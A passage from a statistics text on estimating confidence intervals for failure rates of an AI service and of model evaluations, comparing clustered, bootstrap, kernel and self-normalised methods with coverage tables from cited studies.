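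The number of users can exaggerate how much information there is. In the Alibaba traffic where 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, the effective number of clusters is at most about 36. If the log has only conversation identifiers, the operator can cluster by conversation, but this doesn't account for any dependence between one person's separate conversations.

### Events that affect many users

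Clustering by user does not account for changes that affect many users at once. In the earlier example, a service produces 100 million outputs a day, its failure probability drifts slowly for everyone, and the inflation factor is about 8,000. If a million users account for 100 outputs each, pairs of outputs from the same user raise the variance by only about 0.4%, and nearly all the excess comes from pairs from two different users. Time batches include those pairs when both outputs fall in the same batch, but they leave out the correlation between one user's outputs in different batches.

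A small example shows both errors. Six users each receive 1,000 outputs a day for six days, 36,000 in total. In the first stream, one user gets six failures every day and nobody else gets any. In the second, a broken retrieval system causes six failures for every user on the fourth day. In the third, both happen. The table gives the estimated standard error of the total number of failures.

| Stream | Failures by user | Failures by day | Independent samples | User clusters | Daily batches | Two-way clusters |
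|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning user | 36, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 every day | 6 | 36 | 0 | 33 |
| Event | 6 each | 0, 0, 0, 36, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 33 |
| Both | 42, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6, 42, 6, 6 | 8 | 36 | 36 | 47 |

In the first stream, every day has the same failure rate, so daily batches give a zero-width interval even though the whole count depends on one person. Clustering by user similarly misses the variation caused by the event. When both happen, each method captures only one source of variation. If the sources are independent, their variances add, and the standard error should be about √(36² + 36²), or 51. An interval that includes only half the variance covers the true rate about 83% of the time.

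Two-way clustering includes a pair of outputs if they share a user or a day. Adding the two one-way variances counts a pair twice if it shares both, so the method subtracts the variance from clusters of one user on one day:

V = V(user) + V(day) − V(user and day)

For the third stream this gives 1,296 + 1,296 − 370 = 2,222, whose square root is 47. In the first two streams, the subtraction makes the estimate slightly too small because one of the one-way terms is zero. V can also be negative by chance, in which case the operator can use the larger one-way variance. Economists usually set the degrees of freedom to one less than the number of clusters of the less numerous kind. Six days therefore give five degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.57.

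Even two-way clusters miss some dependence. If someone posts a jailbreak on Monday and other people copy it on Tuesday, the Monday and Tuesday failures share neither a user nor a day. The time batches therefore have to be longer than such events, even when user clusters account for returning users.

### Clustered errors in model evaluations

AI researchers know clustered errors mainly from benchmarks, where Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* introduced the method, taking it from the social sciences. Some benchmarks have groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage or one question translated into several languages. Miller's formula starts from the independent-samples variance and adds the product of the deviations for every pair of questions in the same group. Apart from a small-sample factor, the result equals the sum of squared Rᵤ above, with passages in place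 of users.

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column here gives the correlation that each ratio implies, calculated from the design effect and average group size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual error | Clustered error | Ratio | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
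| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

The implied correlation for DROP is probably too high, because passages with many questions count for more than the average suggests. When two models answer the same questions, Miller applies the formula to the differences between their scores. An operator could do the same after running an old and a new model on the same sample of user requests.

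Later work has mostly tried to get people to use these methods. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for clustered errors and paired comparisons. Its paper cites Miller's threefold ratio as evidence about repeated answers to one question, but the ratio came from different questions about the same passage. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found in 2026 that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a nominal 95% interval would cover the truth only 57% to 76% of the time.

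*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using intervals based on the central limit theorem when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. One of its examples is a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. For clustered data, the threshold applies to the number of groups, so MGSM is near the limit despite its 2,500 questions.

### Resampling prompts and blocks

The bootstrap estimates the standard error by simulation instead of a formula. It draws many artificial datasets from the real one and measures how much the failure rate varies among them. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate intervals in *PersistBench*, a benchmark of how chatbots misuse their stored memories of a user. For each of its two safety tests, they generated three responses to each of 200 prompts and counted a prompt as failed if any response failed.

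1. Draw as many prompts as the test contains, at random and with replacement, keeping all the responses to each prompt together.
2. Compute the failure rate of this artificial dataset.
3. Repeat 1,000 times.
4. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 1,000 rates.

Keeping each prompt's responses together is right in principle, because they tend to fail together. On the test of whether memories leak into unrelated topics, the published rates for one and two attempts imply a correlation of about 0.15 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.5 for the thinking version of Qwen3. But since the three responses become a single grade per prompt, the headline intervals are almost the same as the usual ones. GPT-5.2 failed on 4% of the leakage prompts, with a bootstrap interval of 1.5% to 7.0%, and the usual formula gives 1.3% to 6.7%.

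The procedure also assumes that the prompts are independent. Pulipaka and colleagues produced them with a search that repeatedly modified earlier candidates, and then removed near-duplicates. If related prompts remained, the bootstrap would need to resample whole families of prompts. The bootstrap also can't produce an outcome that isn't in the data. Three models failed on all 200 prompts about users' beliefs, so their intervals run from 100% to 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval would start at 98.2%.

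For a stream without user identifiers, the block bootstrap resamples stretches of time. It draws n/m blocks of m consecutive outputs, starting anywhere in the stream, and joins them into an artificial stream of the original length. This preserves dependence only within each block, so the blocks have to be as long as batches would need to be.

For a failure rate, the block bootstrap is nearly the same calculation as overlapping batch means. Each block in the artificial stream is a randomly chosen overlapping batch, so the variance of the artificial failure rates is the average squared deviation of the batch means, divided by n/m. The only differences are that the bootstrap doesn't correct for the error in p̂ and that its percentiles are equivalent to a multiplier of about 1.96. When each block is a twentieth of the stream, these differences reduce coverage to about 93%.

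In return, the interval can be asymmetric and never goes below zero. If all the failures fall in one of 20 separate blocks, resampling those blocks gives an interval from 0 to 3p̂. But with no failures, the interval still has zero width. Su and colleagues note that the bootstrap's strength is not assuming a central limit theorem, which matters more for complicated statistics than for a mean.

### Kernel estimates with adjusted multipliers

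The Newey–West estimator weights the autocovariances up to a lag limit S and is nearly the same as overlapping batch means. Econometricians have traditionally combined a small S with the normal multiplier of 1.96. *HAR Inference* (Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) gives 0.75n^(1/3) as the textbook rule for S and recommends 1.3√n instead, with a larger multiplier. For a million outputs, the two rules give limits of 75 and 1,300.

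The larger multiplier comes from treating S/n as a fixed fraction instead of assuming that it shrinks to zero. The estimate of σ² then remains random in the limit, as it does with a fixed number of batches, and simulations of Brownian motion give the distribution of the resulting ratio. The 95% multiplier is about 2.1 when S is 5% of the stream, 2.3 when it is 10%, and 4.8 when it is the whole stream. The first figure is consistent with the multiplier of 2.05 for overlapping batches. It is slightly larger because it corrects for the Newey–West estimate of σ², which is about 5% too small at that length.

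Lazarus and colleagues also recommend a method that needs only ordinary t tables. It multiplies the labels by cosine waves that complete 1, 2, 3, … half-cycles over the stream:

Λⱼ = √(2/n) × [X₁ cos(πj × 0.5/n) + X₂ cos(πj × 1.5/n) + … + Xₙ cos(πj(n − 0.5)/n)]

The first wave compares the beginning of the stream with the end, and later waves compare shorter stretches. Each cosine sums to zero over the stream, so p drops out. If the waves are long compared with the range over which outcomes are dependent, the Λⱼ are nearly independent and each is approximately normal with variance σ². The average of the first ν values of Λⱼ² therefore estimates σ² with ν degrees of freedom.

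The recommended number of cosines is ν = 0.4n^(2/3), or 4,000 for a million outputs. Both this rule and 1.3√n assume a correlation of 0.7 between neighbours and minimise a weighted sum of the squared error in the false-alarm rate and the squared loss of power, with 90% of the weight on false alarms. The rules work well for the running example, but on the interleaved stream the Newey–West version would cover the true rate about 49% of the time and the cosine version about 38%. Any estimator must be based on slow enough variation. With only 20 cosines, the average estimate of τ on that stream rises to 17 and coverage to about 94%, slightly better than with 20 batches.

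### Self-normalisation

It is possible to avoid choosing a batch length or lag limit altogether. Let Dₛ be the number of failures in the first s outputs minus sp̂. This is the running total from the CUSUM test. The more strongly the outputs depend on each other, the further it strays from zero. Random scaling, the best-known form of self-normalisation, uses the average square of these excursions:

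V = (D₁² + D₂² + … + Dₙ²) / n²

The interval is p̂ ± 6.75 √V/√n. As with a fixed number of batches, σ cancels in the limit. The multiplier is large because √V averages only 0.38σ. A program can update the interval with a few running sums, since the square of Dₛ expands the same way as the squares in Wu's recursion.

Random scaling is the Newey–West interval with S equal to the length of the stream, apart from a factor of √2 that moves from the standard error to the multiplier. It is simple, but its intervals are wider. *Online Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Data* (Li, Liang and Zhang, 2023) proposes a version that measures the excursions with five polynomials and has a limiting t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The width of its interval therefore has the same limiting distribution as the width of an interval from six batches. The table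 compares the methods when the normal approximation holds.

| Interval | Average half-width in true standard errors | Variation of the half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping batches, a twentieth of the stream | 2.03 | 13% |
| 20 cosines | 2.06 | 16% |
| 20 ordinary batches | 2.07 | 16% |
| Five polynomials, or six batches | 2.45 | 32% |
| Random scaling | 2.55 | 41% |

In the running example, random scaling would give an average half-width of 0.00035, compared with 0.00028 for 20 batches. The wider interval may be reasonable when the operator has no idea how long the dependence lasts. The method still requires the stream to be much longer than the dependence. A shift in the failure rate makes Dₛ vary more, so drift widens this interval too.

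### Batch means in simulations

These widths matter only if the intervals cover the true value about as often as stated. Flegal and Jones's autoregressive simulations, which earlier showed the effect of batch length, also compared methods. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals with batch lengths or lag limits of √n. The fourth method uses the Tukey–Hanning window, whose weights follow a cosine curve instead of a straight line. The independent-samples column follows from the inflation factors of 3 and 39.

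| Correlation | Observations | Independent samples | Batch means | Overlapping | Tukey–Hanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 74% | 94.2% | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 74% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 25% | 83.8% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| 0.95 | 10,000 | 25% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| 0.95 | 100,000 | 25% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 94.5% |

All three corrections remove most of the error and differ little from one another. The amount of data matters much more than the choice of correction. At a correlation of 0.95, the three sample sizes are equivalent to about 26, 260 and 2,600 independent observations. Flegal and Jones recommend the Tukey–Hanning window as a default, but its advantage here is at most about one percentage point, and ordinary batches do better in the shortest series.

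They also compared these methods with regenerative simulation, which some researchers regard as the gold standard. It cuts the stream at points where the future of the process does not depend on its past, so the pieces are exactly independent. In the running example, every acceptable output is such a point. For a medical regression model with runs of 700,000 steps, batch means covered the three coefficients 94.5% to 95.0% of the time, and the regenerative method, with runs of similar average length, covered each 93.8% of the time. An operator of a live service cannot recognise these points, but the result suggests that cutting at arbitrary points loses little.

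### Kernel methods in short series

Lazarus and colleagues studied a regression coefficient with only 200 observations, about as many hourly failure rates as an operator collects in eight days. They used simulations to measure how often a 5% test wrongly rejects the true value. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives the coverage of the matching interval.

| Method | Multiplier | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 |
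|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newey–West, S = 0.75n^(1/3) | 1.96 | 91.2% | 88.6% | 82.0% |
| Newey–West, S = 1.3√n | Adjusted | 93.3% | 92.1% | 89.2% |
| Cosines, ν = 0.4n^(2/3) | Student's t | 93.8% | 92.9% | 90.3% |

A plain mean is easier to cover. At a correlation of 0.7, the textbook method's interval covered the true mean about 86% of the time. With its lag limit of five, the method recovers less than 60% of σ², which accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. Theory predicts 93% to 94% coverage for the other two methods, cosine and Newey–West. In simulations of the mean, the cosine method came close to its predicted coverage, but Newey–West did noticeably worse.

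The same simulations show that random scaling loses power. Lazarus and colleagues found that, compared with a test that uses the true σ², the textbook method lost at most 3 percentage points of power, while Newey–West with S equal to the whole series lost up to 23. An operator who used random scaling to compare a failure rate with a target would control false alarms well but could miss a substantial share of real departures from the target.

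### Random scaling against overlapping batches

Li and colleagues compared online versions of these methods in five experiments with learning algorithms. Three used Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of its actions by trial and error. One fitted a logistic regression to correlated data, and one trained a small low-rank update to a matrix. They ran each experiment 250 times. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals after 100,000 updates. The bootstrap used about a tenth as many updates, to keep the amount of computation similar.

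| Experiment | Five polynomials | Random scaling | Overlapping batches | Online bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, six-state chain | 91.2% | 94.4% | 84.4% | 94.4% |
| Q-learning, linear approximation | 95.2% | 94.8% | 83.2% | 92.4% |
| Q-learning, grid with a cliff | 94.4% | 92.4% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Logistic regression | 94.4% | 93.2% | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Low-rank update | 96.8% | 96.0% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

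With 250 repetitions, 95% coverage has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the first two columns are mostly consistent with the intended level. The polynomial intervals were 4% to 10% shorter than the random-scaling ones. The limiting distributions imply that they should be 4% shorter.

Overlapping batches look clearly worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to slow estimation of the long-run variance, but the interval's multiplier of 1.96 seems at least as important. Their batches follow Wu's recursion, with blocks that grow very quickly because the paths of these algorithms have long-lasting dependence. After 100,000 updates there are only 11 blocks, and the longest contains 29% of the data. The variance estimate is then about as uncertain as one from six ordinary batches, and about 15% too low on average. Using 1.96 with such an estimate would give coverage of only about 87%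 even on an ideal series, and the average in the table is 86%. The bootstrap has a similar problem because it also uses 1.96, with a standard error estimated from ten perturbed copies of the algorithm. This should give coverage of about 92%, which is also the average in the table.

The experiment is therefore better evidence against using the normal multiplier than against using batches. Six equal batches with the t multiplier of 2.57 would probably have done about as well as the polynomials.

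### Coverage for 0/1 labels

None of these three studies used rare 0/1 labels. The phone-sensor experiment by Habib and Shihab is closer to a failure log because it used the actual errors of a group of classifiers, but its error rate was about 40 times that of the running example. The survey simulations by Franco and colleagues also used 0/1 data, but with even higher rates.

For the running example, a standard correction to the normal approximation for skewed data gives a coverage of about 94% for the interval from 20 batches. In about four fifths of the misses, the whole interval lies below the true rate, as with the short windows in the section on rare failures. If an operator used the upper end of the interval as a safety limit, the true rate would therefore exceed that limit nearly 5% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.
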